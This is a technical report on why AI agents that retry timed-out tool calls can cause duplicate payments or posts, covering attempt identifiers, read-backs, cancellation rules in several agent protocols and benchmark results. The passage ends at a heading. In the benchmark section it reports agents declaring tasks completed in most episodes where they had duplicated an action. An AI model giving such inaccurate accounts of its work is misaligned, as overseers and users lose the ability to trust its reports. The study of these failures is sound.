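# Stopping a superseded request when an AI agent retries: attempt identifiers, cancellation, idempotency keys and fencing tokens

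## What a timeout leaves unknown when an agent acts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to send emails, open tickets, deploy code or pay bills. Each call is a request to another computer, often one that another company runs, over a network that sometimes loses or delays messages. If no answer arrives within a set time, the agent's software stops waiting (a timeout) and very often sends the request again. The timeout happens only on the agent's side, so the first request may still be in a queue on the other computer and may take effect a minute later, in addition to the new one.

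Programmers had this problem long before AI agents existed, starting when they first let a program on one machine run a procedure on another. They developed several ways to deal with the old request: label it, check its status, cancel it, give it and its replacement a shared key, give the replacement a higher number that takes precedence, or withdraw the permission the old request depends on. These methods do different jobs, and a label alone, for example, doesn't stop a request.

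In this report, an operation is the one thing the user wants done, however many tries it takes. An attempt is one request sent for that operation, and a retry is any attempt after the first. The provider is the service that receives the request and carries it out. The effect is the lasting change that results, such as a payment or a sent email.

### One invoice, two kinds of retry

Suppose an agent is paying a supplier's invoice of $480. It sends attempt 1 at 0 s. It has no answer by 30 s, so it times out and sends attempt 2, which succeeds at 32 s and returns a confirmation. The agent reports the invoice as paid. But attempt 1 is still in a queue, and the provider carries it out at 90 s, so the supplier receives $960 in total. We call this case the plain retry.

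In a variant of this example, which we'll call the corrected retry, the user notices between the attempts that two digits of the amount are swapped and changes it from $480 to $408. If both attempts go through, the supplier receives $888. This is still one operation, because the user wants to pay this supplier once for this invoice, but the two attempts are now for different amounts.

The two cases need different remedies. In the plain retry, the attempts are interchangeable, so any rule that lets one through and blocks the other will work. The simplest is for the provider to accept whichever request arrives first. In the corrected retry, that rule would make the provider pay the $480 from attempt 1 and reject the correction, so the user would overpay by $72. Because attempt 1 is wrong, this case needs a rule that gives the newer request precedence over the older one, even when the older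 one arrives first.

In both cases, attempt 1 is a stale attempt from 30 s onwards because the caller has given up on it but it can still take effect. When it takes effect at 90 s, that is a late commit.

### From dispatch to acknowledgement

Four moments in the life of a request are easy to run together. Dispatch is when the request leaves the caller. Acceptance is when the provider takes responsibility for it, for instance by writing it to a queue. Commit is when the effect becomes durable, here when the money moves. Acknowledgement is when a reply reaches the caller. With plausible times filled in, the invoice looks like this:

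| Time | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Dispatch | | It has asked for a payment |
| 1 s | Acceptance | | Nothing more |
| 30 s | Waiting in the queue | Dispatch | No answer to attempt 1 |
| 32 s | Waiting in the queue | Commit and acknowledgement | One payment went through |
| 90 s | Commit | | Nothing more |
| 91 s | The reply reaches a closed connection | | Nothing more |

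The problem arises in the 89 seconds between the acceptance of attempt 1 and its commit. Delays like this are common. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, describes a request whose sender will wait 10 seconds but which spends 11 seconds in an overloaded server's queue before work on it starts. Unless the server checks how long the request has waited, it does the work even though the caller has already given up. Attempt 2 can easily overtake such a request if it reaches a less busy machine.

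An acknowledgement can also be ambiguous, because a provider may send it as soon as it accepts a request or only once the effect is durable. An agent that mistakes the first kind for the second will think a payment has finished when the provider has only accepted the request. According to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), recovery software has to know in advance, among other things, whether a provider's response certifies that an attempt is settled or only that it was received.

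### Five states behind one timeout

Engineers set a timeout knowing that it will sometimes expire while the service is working normally. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of these false timeouts, such as 0.1% (about one call in a thousand), and setting the timeout at the matching percentile of the service's measured response times.

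At 30 s, the agent doesn't know what happened to attempt 1. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of how agents recover from lost replies, distinguishes five states: absent, committed, late, partial and duplicated. For the invoice, with a provider that treats every request as new, these states mean the following:

| State | What has become of attempt 1 | If the agent pays again | If the agent stops |
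|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | It never ran and never will | One payment | No payment |
| Committed | The money moved, and the network lost the reply | Two payments | One payment |
| Late | It is still on its way and will commit at 90 s | Two payments | One payment, at 90 s |
| Partial | It covered a batch of invoices, and only some went through | Double payment of some | No payment of the rest |
| Duplicated | The network delivered it twice, and both copies ran | Three payments | Two payments |

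In the first three rows, the agent knows only that no reply came in 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, the payment may have gone through but the reply got lost, or the request may still be in the queue. The error message has no field that distinguishes these cases, because the software that produces it runs on the agent's side of the network and has no more information than the agent does. A batch that stopped halfway can also end without a reply. So can duplicated state, but it can just as well come with an ordinary success message, which gives the agent no reason to suspect a problem.

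Absent requests do occur. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a system with a timeout of about 20 milliseconds that also covered setting up a secure connection. Right after each deployment, new connections took longer than that to set up, and some calls timed out, presumably before the request itself had left the machine. Retrying was correct there and it worked, but in the committed row the same retry pays the supplier twice.

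Neither choice is right in every row of the last two columns. Paying again is correct only if attempt 1 is absent, and stopping is correct only if attempt 1 has committed or will commit. The state can also change while the agent is thinking. If attempt 1 is late at 30 s and committed at 90 s, an agent that looks for the payment at 40 s finds none, just as it would if the request had been lost.

### What a caller can be promised

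The standard vocabulary for this comes from work on remote procedure calls. A remote procedure call looks to the programmer like an ordinary function call, but software sends the arguments to another machine, waits, and returns the result. In *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984), Birrell and Nelson described such a system from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and stated what its callers could count on. If the call returns, the procedure ran exactly once, but if the caller gets an exception, the procedure ran once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

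Engineers now call this an at-most-once guarantee, which means the system may leave the action undone but will not do it twice. The alternative is an at-least-once guarantee. Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, the thesis behind the later system, describes a caller that keeps resending a request until it gets a reply, while the other machine may run the procedure each time a copy arrives. The reply confirms that the action happened, but the caller cannot determine how many times it happened or which copy of the request the reply answers. Nelson doubted that this guarantee was of much use to a system designer. It is harmless for reading a file but unsuitable for paying an invoice, which could be paid more than once.

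Nelson found that exactly-once execution is easy to provide as long as nothing crashes. If machines can crash, even a call inside a single computer isn't guaranteed to run exactly once, because after a restart the program resumes from its last saved point and can repeat the call. Products that advertise exactly-once behaviour today generally mean that a request may be sent many times but takes effect once, which requires a receiver that can recognise a repeat.

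Birrell and Nelson's receiver could do that within limits. Every call carried an identifier made up of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number that only increased. The receiving machine kept a table of the last number received from each process and could discard any call whose number was not higher. This catches copies that the system itself resends, but if a program receives the exception and calls again, the new call has a higher number and the receiving machine runs it. An agent's retry is this kind of new call, so the guarantee does not extend to the task the user wanted done.

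Their system also had no time limit on a call. While the caller waited, it sent small probe packets to check that the other machine was still responding, at first soon after the call and eventually once every five minutes. It would wait forever as long as the probes were answered. Under those rules the agent would not have given up at 30 s. It would have received its confirmation shortly after 90 s and would not have started attempt 2. The late state is therefore partly a result of the caller's time limit. Without a limit, however, the caller hangs forever if the procedure on the other machine gets stuck. Birrell and Nelson accepted this because local calls hang in the same way, but few people who run agents would, and a waiting call also ties up memory and connections. Removing the limit also doesn't cover every case, since a broken network can produce the exception while the procedure keeps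 running on the other machine.

Nelson's thesis also describes a scheme closer to the corrected retry, called last-of-many, which he credits to Butler Lampson. Each resend gets a new number, and the caller accepts only the reply that matches the latest one. In Nelson's example, the caller sends three calls. The reply to call 1 is lost, the reply to call 2 arrives too late, so the caller discards it, and the caller accepts the reply to call 3. But the scheme doesn't prevent or undo what the earlier calls do on the other machine, so a stale request for $480 would still move $480.

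Lampson uses the word "orphan" for a call that keeps running after the machine that started it has crashed. Nelson chose to have a recovering machine kill all its orphans before repeating any of its calls. Attempt 1 in the corrected retry is nearly an orphan, except that its caller is still running and has abandoned it. Nelson was designing for a system in which every machine ran compatible software and could help kill orphans, whereas an agent that pays through an outside provider can stop only what the provider lets it stop.

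### Where the retries come from

So far the agent has made one decision to retry. In practice several pieces of software can make that decision, one on top of another:

- The HTTP client, the code that opens the connection and moves the bytes, may try again after a connection error.
- The software kit, a library that a provider hands to its customers, often retries by default.
- The harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, may repeat a call that came back with an error.
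- A workflow engine, which keeps track of the steps in a long job, may run a whole step again if it did not finish.
- The model may read the error message and choose to call the tool again.

Most of this list appears in a blog post, tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent*, which also describes a customer who got three refunds for one return after the refund tool timed out twice. The post names no company, so the story is at best an illustration. The evidence for the software kit is better. *Retries*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, documents a Python kit, released as a developer preview, that automatically retries when a connection drops or a reply does not arrive in time. It makes up to three attempts, counting the original, and waits at most 50 milliseconds before the second and 100 before the third. AWS's *Retry behavior* lists the same retry mode as the default for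 its kits generally.

When an HTTP client or SDK retries, it resends the same request with the same amount. The correction to $408 can only come from higher up, from the user through the model. This makes the corrected retry riskier than it first looked, because a lower layer may still be resending the $480 request while the $408 request is on its way.

The layers also multiply. Suppose the software kit, the harness and the workflow engine each allow three attempts. The engine runs the step up to three times. In each run the harness makes the tool call up to three times, and for each of those the kit sends the request up to three times, which gives

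3 × 3 × 3 = 27

sendings for one operation, before the model has decided to retry anything. In general the ceiling is the product of the limits at each layer, and a request reaches it only if every sending fails or appears to. From the model's seat most of this is invisible: a single timeout message can stand for nine sendings, three by the kit for each of three by the harness. The invoice example keeps things simple by assuming that nothing below the agent retries.

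A limit of three retries allows four attempts, because the first attempt is not a retry. In Google's example, three layers each retry three times, so one request can cause 4³ = 64 attempts. Amazon Builders' Library gives a figure of 243 for a stack of five services with "three retries" at each, but 243 is 3⁵, which counts only three attempts per service. Counting the first attempt as well, as Google does, gives 4⁵ = 1,024.

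Both companies worry that a flood of retries will bring down a struggling database, and the usual safeguards are meant to prevent that. The AWS preview kit, for example, has a retry budget of 500 tokens and deducts 14 for each retry after an ordinary failure, so about 35 retries in a row go through before the budget stops them. That limit protects a server from overload, but a single retry is enough to pay the supplier's invoice twice. The Builders' Library's best practice for operations that use few resources, to retry at only one point in the stack, has the same limitation. It lowers the maximum number of sendings from 27 to three, or to two if that one layer retries only once, but the plain retry needs only two to pay out $960.

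## Attempt identifiers and status checks

If one payment can be sent 27 times, the caller and provider need a way to tell the attempts apart. An attempt identifier is a label, usually a number or a random string, that the caller puts on one attempt. The provider copies it into the reply, and both sides can log it. In Birrell and Nelson's system, the receiving machine used such a label to discard repeated packets, and the calling machine used it to check that a result belonged to the current call and wasn't the much-delayed result of an earlier one.

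An attempt identifier lets an agent's software match replies to requests and ignore a reply that comes too late. Engineers can later use it to match entries in the agent's log with entries in the provider's. The agent can also use it to ask the provider about a specific attempt, but the identifier does not affect the request itself.

### The invoice with labels on

Suppose the agent's software marks the first payment request A1 and the second A2, and keeps listening for replies after a timeout. The reply to A2 arrives at 32 s, and the software passes it to the model. The reply to A1 arrives at 91 s, but the software has given up on that attempt, so it drops the reply, as the caller does in Nelson's last-of-many scheme. The agent's records show one invoice and one confirmation, but the supplier has $960. Dropping the reply didn't prevent the extra payment because A1 had already moved the money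 at 90 s.

The attempt identifier helps a little more when the retry corrects the amount, because it keeps the software from treating a late "payment complete" message for $480 as the response to its $408 request. Both payments still go through, so the supplier receives $888 in total.

The software should not treat a late reply as the answer to the current call, but it should log the reply and alert someone. If a success reply labeled A1 arrives after A2 has succeeded, it may be the only notice the agent gets that it has paid twice, and it shows which payment to refund. If the provider stores the label with the payment, a bookkeeper who finds two payments of $480 can tell whether they were two attempts to pay one invoice or payments for two invoices of the same amount.

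Catching repeats by their labels also depends on how long the receiver remembers the labels. Birrell and Nelson let the receiving machine forget an idle caller's last number after an interval, suggesting five minutes, because they expected no more copies of old packets by then. If a copy did arrive later, it would look like the first call from a new caller, and the machine would run it. The scheme therefore relied on a limit to how late a message could arrive.

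### Operation, tool call and attempt

An agent's software usually handles three kinds of identifier, and mixing them up causes trouble. Suppose the model calls the payment tool twice for the same invoice, and each time the provider's software kit sends the request up to three times:

| Identifier | When a new one is needed | How many for this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Operation identifier | The user wants something new done | 1 |
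| Tool-call ID | The model calls a tool | 2 |
| Attempt number | A request leaves the machine | Up to 6 |

The harness uses the tool-call ID to return each result to the right call, since a model may make several calls at once. The ID doesn't work as an operation identifier, because when the model decides to try again, the new call gets a new ID and the two payments look unrelated. It doesn't work as an attempt number either, because the kit sends the request three times with the same ID, and a late reply could belong to any of them.

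According to AWS's guidance for agent builders, everything else depends on an identifier that stays the same across retries. Before carrying out an operation, the software looks for a result stored under that identifier and returns it if the earlier try succeeded. An agent that hands part of its work to another agent passes along the identifier or one derived from it. This avoids repeating finished work, but at 30 s the store has no result for attempt 1 because the payment is still in another party's queue.

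### Asking the provider

Before retrying a failed request, the agent can ask the provider whether the request took effect. This query is called a read-back. The agent can ask for a list of payments to this supplier or, if the provider supports it, for the status of attempt A1.

The second question is better because "pending" is a possible answer. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) describes such a query, in a design where a central service approves and carries out agents' actions. A worker that has lost the reply sends the same identifier again. The service checks its ledger and reports whether the effect is accepted, pending, completed or in need of reconciliation, without carrying out the action a second time. An agent that got "pending" at 40 s would know to leave attempt 1 alone. This guarantee doesn't automatically extend to outside systems, so the adapter that connects to each one has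 to provide it.

There is still a gap if the answer is "no record of A1". The request may be lost, or it may be waiting in some queue that the provider's database knows nothing about. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give an exact condition for when such an answer justifies a retry. Let W be the set of all situations, or worlds, that fit both what the agent has seen and what the provider guarantees. Without a working idempotency key, a retry is justified only if

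for every w in W: Terminal(w) and EffectFree(w).

The original attempt is Terminal if it has ended and can't commit later, and EffectFree if it left no effect behind. An ordinary "not found" can mean that the attempt failed and is over, that it is still running, or that it committed but the read is out of date. Only the first case meets both conditions. A retry is right in that case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

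In Liu and colleagues' simulator, an authoritative lookup returns "not executed" only after the attempt has ended without an effect. They built in this guarantee, and a real provider would have to do the same, for instance by using fencing tokens to refuse the old attempt once the lookup has returned that status.

Models readily retry on much weaker evidence than this. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 that a call had timed out and that the current state was "not found". The models had no idempotency key and could retry, wait, stop or leave the matter unresolved. They chose to retry in 648 of 768 decisions. The rate fell by 17 to 27 percentage points when "retry" came first in the list of options, although the order has no bearing on whether the payment went through. Liu and colleagues don't count these retries as errors, because the prompt never explained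 that a read could be stale or an attempt still pending.

### Why checking has a limit

Li defines when an agent can't tell two states of a request apart. The states are observation-equivalent for a given response if that response is equally likely in both and every read made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result in both. After a timeout, the absent, committed and late states are all observation-equivalent. An agent can tell a committed payment from an absent one once the payment appears in the provider's list, which may be at the first read. A late payment can't appear there until it commits.

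Li's Proposition 1 gives a limit on any recovery method that relies on checking alone when an action is unsafe to repeat and has no idempotency key. Let δ be the time between the timeout and the late commit, and λ the delay before a committed effect appears in reads. A policy is any rule that chooses the next action from what the agent has observed. If a policy is certain to get the payment made within a time T when attempt 1 is absent, it is certain to pay twice when attempt 1 is late and δ > T + λ.

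Suppose an agent checks the payment list every ten seconds and pays again if the list is still empty ten minutes after the timeout, so T is 600 s. Suppose also that the list is always current, so λ is 0.

1. If attempt 1 is absent, the invoice gets paid only if the agent sends another request. This agent does so at 600 s.
2. Now suppose that attempt 1 is late and will commit 700 s after the timeout. Up to 600 s, every check returns an empty list, exactly as before.
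3. The agent acts only on what it has observed, and it has observed the same things. So at 600 s it pays again.
4. At 700 s attempt 1 commits, and the supplier has $960.

An agent that waits an hour has the same problem with a commit that comes after 3,700 s. Choosing at random when to retry doesn't help, since the same random choices lead to the same action in both worlds. (Li's condition is stricter than it needs to be. A slow read path only makes the two worlds look alike for longer, so any δ greater than T is already enough.)

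The proposition shows that however long an agent waits before retrying, a long enough delay can still lead to a duplicate payment. Checking works when the delay is shorter than the wait. In the original example, attempt 1 commits 60 s after the timeout, so the ten-minute agent would find the payment and stop. An agent can avoid the duplicate by never retrying and reporting that it doesn't know whether the payment went through, but then the supplier goes unpaid whenever attempt 1 was lost. The alternative is to know the longest possible delay and wait that long before checking and retrying.

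### LIMBO's late commits

Li built a benchmark called LIMBO, described in a September 2026 preprint, to measure how often this happens to real models. It simulates six services (social posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment) on a virtual clock. The tasks come from twelve templates, such as announcing a release on two platforms or charging several customers for an invoice. The simulator injects a fault at a chosen request. For example, it may carry out the request but lose the reply, or delay carrying it out until 90 seconds after the agent sent it.

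The agent sees the same timeout message, byte for byte, in both cases. A hidden ledger records every committed effect, and the grader counts a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Li ran nine models for a total of 25,930 episodes, some inside commercial agent harnesses.

The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when only the reply was lost, and in 56% when the request was late. Rates for late requests ranged from 25% for gpt-6-astra to 72% for grok-4.7. Each model's 95% interval extends 12 to 17 points either side of its rate.

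Both results arise because these models nearly always check whether the action took effect before doing anything else after a timeout. If only the reply was lost, they find the effect and stop, but if the request is late, they find nothing and send it again. Every task also ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which made the agents more careful. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, late-commit duplicates rose from 58% to 71%.

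In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn, but the request timed out. It listed the recent posts and published again, successfully. It then listed the posts again, opened a ticket, sent an email and reported the task as completed. The post from the first attempt appeared at 90 s. Given the same task and fault, gpt-6-astra consulted a simulated human operator instead of guessing, and only one post was published.

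In Li's main experiment, the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had produced a duplicate. If a request commits late, such a report can even be accurate when the agent writes it.

Li also checked that the simulator didn't reveal the hidden state. He compared matched episodes that differed only in whether the timed-out request had committed. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% when he ran the same episode twice.

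### When the read path is slow

It is harder to choose how long to wait before checking when a completed action takes time to become visible. In LIMBO, a sent email can take up to 120 s to appear in the Sent folder. Suppose an agent requests an email at 0 s, the mail service sends it at 90 s, and it appears in the folder at 210 s. An agent that times out at 30 s and has read the documentation waits the full 120 s, checks the folder at 150 s, finds nothing and sends the email again. The documented delay starts when the email is sent, but the agent counted from its timeout error because it could not see when the email was sent.

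This is close to what Li observed. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request created a duplicate, and 99% of them used read paths that lag. In the 297 episodes where the agent resent the request within a minute, only 69% produced a duplicate, presumably because some of those writes accepted keys. In the 84 episodes where the agent never resent the request, the action was done exactly once about 99% of the time.

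Read lag causes duplicates even without a late commit. Li looked separately at cases where only the reply was lost and the agent read back before resending. The duplicate rate was 0.8% on read paths that were always current and 13.4% on those that lagged.

The strongest models duplicated fewer writes when they had no read path for checking them. Averaged over several kinds of fault, they duplicated 13% of writes with no read path, 28% with a current one and 31% with a slow one. Without a read path, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. When they had one, they usually checked it and trusted the result.

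Li concludes that a read path that can't show lagging effects is worse than no read path at all. I put less weight on the lag, because up-to-date read paths did almost as badly. Even an up-to-date list of completed payments leaves out those still in flight. In a separate test, Li gave the checking software perfect knowledge of the current state, and it still let duplicates through in 46% of episodes with a 90-second delay.

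The comparison also makes having no read path look better than it is. Only one platform in the sandbox lacks one, and the simulated operator always tells the truth and answers after 15 minutes. By then, a request delayed by 90 seconds has already gone through. A colleague who checked the same stale list immediately could also miss the request.

### Waiting out the delay

If a provider guarantees that no request commits more than Δ after it is sent, the agent can wait for Δ plus the read lag and then check. An empty result then means the request has not committed and never will. Li tested this with four models and a wrapper that held back any repeat of an unresolved request until the assumed bound had passed. In one series every late request committed 90 s after sending, and in the other the delay varied between 40 s and 2 h. In the results, success means that the task was done and no action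 happened twice, and times are average simulated minutes per episode.

| Assumed bound | Fixed 90 s delay: success | Time | Varying delay: share within the bound | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 39% | 2.9 | – | 34% | 2.8 |
| 60 s | 43% | 3.2 | 12% | 42% | 2.9 |
| 120 s | 99% | 3.8 | – | – | – |
| 300 s | 99% | 6.2 | 50% | 67% | 6.1 |
| 900 s | – | – | 62% | 71% | 14.3 |
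| 3,600 s | – | – | 82% | 84% | 49.9 |

With the fixed delay, success depends almost entirely on whether the assumed bound is longer than the real one. Raising the assumed bound from 60 to 120 s increased success from 43% to 99% and added about half a minute. With the varying delay, a bound of an hour used almost 50 minutes per episode and still left 16% of episodes with a duplicate. Success is slightly higher than the share of delays within the bound because some agents never tried to resend. A simulated policy given each request's commit time in advance reached 99% in 19.5 minutes, which is the best that waiting can do here. Giving every write an idempotency key did almost as well in 1.5 minutes.

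Li chose the spread of delays himself, and the percentages depend on it. His delays also stop at two hours, so a two-hour bound would have caught all of them. The argument that some requests will outlast any wait holds only if delays have no upper limit, and only a provider can say whether its own delays have one.

Waiting is therefore sound when the provider documents a maximum and enforces it, for example by discarding any request that has been in its queue too long. A measured percentile isn't enough, because the requests that time out are already the slow ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 takes more than 30 s and one in 10,000 takes more than 120 s. Then one in ten of the requests that outlast a 30-second timeout is still running at 120 s.

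The bound must also cover the whole trip, including any queue in front of the provider and any retries inside it, and must be measured from the last time the request was sent. If the software kit resent the request at 25 s, a 120-second bound runs out at 145 s, and the resend may not be visible to the agent. According to Li, few providers document a bound, and none of LIMBO's simulated tools does.

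### Checking before every retry

Some developers build the check into software that wraps the tool, so that the model can't skip it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026) describes one such wrapper. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper pauses and then runs a verifier, a read-only test written for that action. If the verifier returns "true", the effect is present and the wrapper reports success. If it returns "false", the effect is absent and the wrapper resends the request with the same idempotency key. If it returns "unknown", the state is inconclusive and the wrapper sends nothing for now.

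Mansoor and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks: activating a customer account (which includes sending one welcome message) and recording an invoice. They used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and ran each combination of task, method and fault level 25 times. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after dispatch and 25% of reads were stale.

For comparison, one agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Without the wrapper, it duplicated actions in 20%, 44% and 72% of customer runs at the low, medium and high fault levels. With the wrapper, it did so in 0%, 16% and 20%. On the invoice task, the wrapper reduced the rates from 32%, 52% and 76% to the same 0%, 16% and 20%.

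The reductions are large, but the baseline agent was about as careless as an agent can be, and the wrapper added keys as well as status checks. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in every setting, but two of their six comparisons narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

They also ran a separate test of the wrapper's parts on the customer task. Blind retries produced duplicates in about 42% of runs, compared with about 20% for a version that checked but never retried and about 28% for the full wrapper. Adding retries therefore seems to have increased duplicates, even after a check. They don't explain why the version without retries had any duplicates. I suspect the model read the reported failure and called the tool again.

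Li rebuilt the checking part, without the keys, and ran it in LIMBO over a mix of faults. It lowered the duplicate rate of the weakest of four models from 40% to 35%. The rates for the other three barely changed (20% to 22%, 23% to 23%, and 26% to 27%) because those models already checked for themselves. When late commits were the only fault, the duplicate rate was 62% with a wrapper that checked immediately and 61% without it.

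With this design, a retry that corrects the amount can cause a second payment. Mansoor and colleagues' test for the invoice task requires the recorded amount to match the amount in the request, which helps catch half-finished writes. Suppose a payment verifier is written the same way, attempt 1 has already paid $480, and the agent retries with a corrected amount of $408. The verifier finds no payment of $408 and returns "False", so the wrapper sends the second payment. The idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because the wrapper computes it partly from the contents of the request and the new amount produces a new key. The verifier should look for any payment under the operation identifier, whatever the amount.

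Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that without keys, a race can still produce a duplicate in a "small window". For the invoice, that window is 50 seconds, which isn't small. If the verifier runs at 40 s and returns "False", the wrapper pays again, and attempt 1 then commits at 90 s. In general, the window lasts as long as the provider might hold the request. A second race occurs if the harness and the workflow engine each run the check, because both can find no payment and then both can pay. To prevent either race from producing a duplicate, the provider has to check for an earlier payment at the moment it commits a new one.

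## Cancelling a request that has already been sent

Looking for the payment doesn't stop attempt 1. The agent can ask the provider to cancel it, but it can't pull the original request back from the network or the provider's queue. The cancellation is a second message that takes time to arrive and can get lost, and it has no effect until the provider's software acts on it.

### Before, during and after the work

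In the invoice example, a worker (a program that takes jobs off the queue) picks up attempt 1 at 80 s, starts checking the supplier's bank details, and moves the money at 90 s. The agent now sends a cancellation when it gives up at 30 s.

If the cancellation arrives at 31 s, the payment is still in the queue and the provider can delete it. Nexilume Research (2026), in *Nexus*, tested this order of events once on a platform for running agents, using made-up account balances. The caller cancelled a task before any worker had claimed it, and the platform closed the task and charged nothing.

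If the cancellation arrives at 85 s, a worker that checks for cancellations just before it moves the money will stop, but one that checked only when it took the job, at 80 s, will still pay at 90 s. A cancellation must therefore arrive before the worker's last check, which can be well before the commit. A worker processing a batch of invoices can also stop halfway, with some of them already paid.

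If the network delays the cancellation until 95 s, the money will already have moved. Getting it back would take a new action, such as a refund or a recall under the bank's rules.

A cancellation can arrive before the request it refers to if the two travel by different routes. A provider that ignores cancellations for requests it hasn't received will then make the payment when the request arrives. To prevent this, the provider has to store the cancelled identifier and refuse the request that carries it.

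| When the cancellation arrives | What happens to the $480 | What an honest provider can tell the caller |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Paid later, unless the provider remembers the cancellation | It has no such request, which doesn't rule out a payment |
| In the queue, at 31 s | Not paid | Stopped, no payment |
| During the work, at 85 s | Paid or not, depending on where the code checks | Stopped or paid, once the worker has finished |
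| After the commit, at 95 s | Already paid | Paid at 90 s |

Many providers only acknowledge that the cancellation arrived. This acknowledgement is the same in every row, so the caller can't learn anything about the payment from it.

An acknowledgement from the worker itself doesn't guarantee that the request has stopped, either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a worker confirmed that it had scheduled an effect, then acknowledged a cancellation from the test program. The worker still presented the effect to the resource, which accepted it. The resource rejected the same effect only when it was configured to refuse old work. The testers wrote the worker to behave this way, so the test shows that an effect can follow an acknowledged cancellation, but not how often this happens.

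### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which the agent's software is the client and each tool sits behind a server. Under the rules on the *Cancellation* page of MCP's 28 July 2026 version, the client cancels a request by sending a notification (a message that gets no reply) with the request's ID and an optional reason.

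The server should then stop processing the request, free the resources it was using and send no response. It may ignore the notification if it doesn't recognize the ID, has already finished the request or can't cancel it. In documents of this kind, "should" allows exceptions for a good reason and "may" leaves the choice open. A server whose tools can't be interrupted can therefore follow the rules without ever stopping a request.

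The client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled the request. Some rule like this is necessary because the server may have sent its response before the cancellation notification reached it. As with any late reply, the client can log the response without passing it to the model.

Under these rules, the client can't tell whether the server stopped in time, had already finished, or couldn't stop. If the server stopped in time, it sends nothing. In the other two cases it may send a result, but the client is supposed to ignore it.

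A client that follows the recommendations sets a timeout on every request and cancels the request when the timeout expires, so it also cancels far more often than a user presses "Stop". In the invoice example, the client would cancel attempt 1 at 30 s without any decision by the model, and the model would then choose whether to pay again.

### When a closed connection counts as cancellation

In this version of MCP, a client that talks to a server over the web cancels a request by closing the stream that carries the server's response to it. The server must treat a disconnect as a cancellation, and neither side expects a separate notification. When the server runs as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages through its standard input and output, there is no separate stream to close, so the client must send a cancellation notification.

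Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* page for its Ruby SDK explains the difference. In the newer version, no session connects web requests, so a cancellation sent as a separate web request cannot reach the request it refers to.

If closing the stream cancels a request, the server can't distinguish a lost Wi-Fi connection from a deliberate cancellation, so it may abandon a payment that the user still wants. If the user's laptop loses power, nothing closes the connection properly, and the server may not detect the loss for some time. A client that cancels by closing the stream also can't receive or log a late confirmation, because the response would have used that stream.

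The rule also covers only the connection between the MCP client and server. The server often forwards requests to another company's payment service. It can stop its own work and free its memory at 31 s while the forwarded request still waits in the payment company's queue. To stop that request, the server would have to send a separate cancellation, and the payment company would have to accept it.

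### Cancelling a task

For long jobs, an MCP server can answer a tool call with a task, an identifier the client uses to check the job's status and later get its result. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision moved tasks into a separate extension of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, which sets out the extension's rules, forbids using the ordinary cancellation notification for tasks. The client instead sends a cancel request, which the server must acknowledge.

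The acknowledgement is empty, and the server is not required to stop the work. It may still report the task as "working" afterwards, and the task may still end as "completed" if the work finished first. The client may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation.

For a payment, the client should instead keep checking the task's status until it is final. If the status is "completed", the client knows that attempt 1 ran, which it could never learn from the plain notification. "Cancelled" is harder to interpret because the extension defines it as cancelled before completion, and a job can have a lasting effect without completing.

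### Agent2Agent and the Agent Client Protocol

Agent2Agent is a standard for one agent to hand work to another, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists cancelling a task among its core operations. According to Google Cloud's *Method* reference for this call, a successful cancellation returns the task itself, and the caller should expect no more updates about it if the agent supports cancellation. The protocol also has a specific error for tasks that can't be cancelled, which MCP clients don't get. However, the work may continue after the updates stop. An agent that had already passed the payment on to a bank could comply by sending no more updates, even if the payment still went through.

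The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents. Its cancellation message became a stable part of the standard on 29 June 2026 (Agent Client Protocol, *request cancellation stabilized*, 2026). Support is optional, partly because a program that does one thing at a time may be unable to react to a cancellation while it is busy.

The main rule in Agent Client Protocol's *Cancellation* is the reverse of MCP's, because a receiver that supports the cancellation message must still answer the original request. If it had already finished, or didn't cancel, it sends the normal result. If it did cancel, it sends either a result that the method defines for this case or error code −32800. A caller that keeps listening can therefore tell whether the request finished or was cancelled, provided the connection holds.

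A separate message cancels all active work in a session. The agent stops, sends its last updates and must then report that it is idle because of a cancellation. It should also ignore late answers to permission requests, so that a user who clicks "Allow" on an old prompt doesn't restart the cancelled work.

| What the caller cancels | Reply to the cancellation | What happens to the original reply |
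|---|---|---|
| MCP request | None | The server should withhold it, and the client should ignore it |
| MCP task | Empty acknowledgement | The client can still ask for the final status |
| Agent2Agent task | The task, or an error | Updates should stop |
| Agent Client Protocol request | None | The receiver must send it, as a result or an error |

The Agent Client Protocol's rule is the most useful of these for a caller deciding whether to pay again, because the caller still gets a reply to the original request. But the error code −32800 means only that the work stopped early, and doesn't show what the work had already changed.

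### Code that has to check for itself

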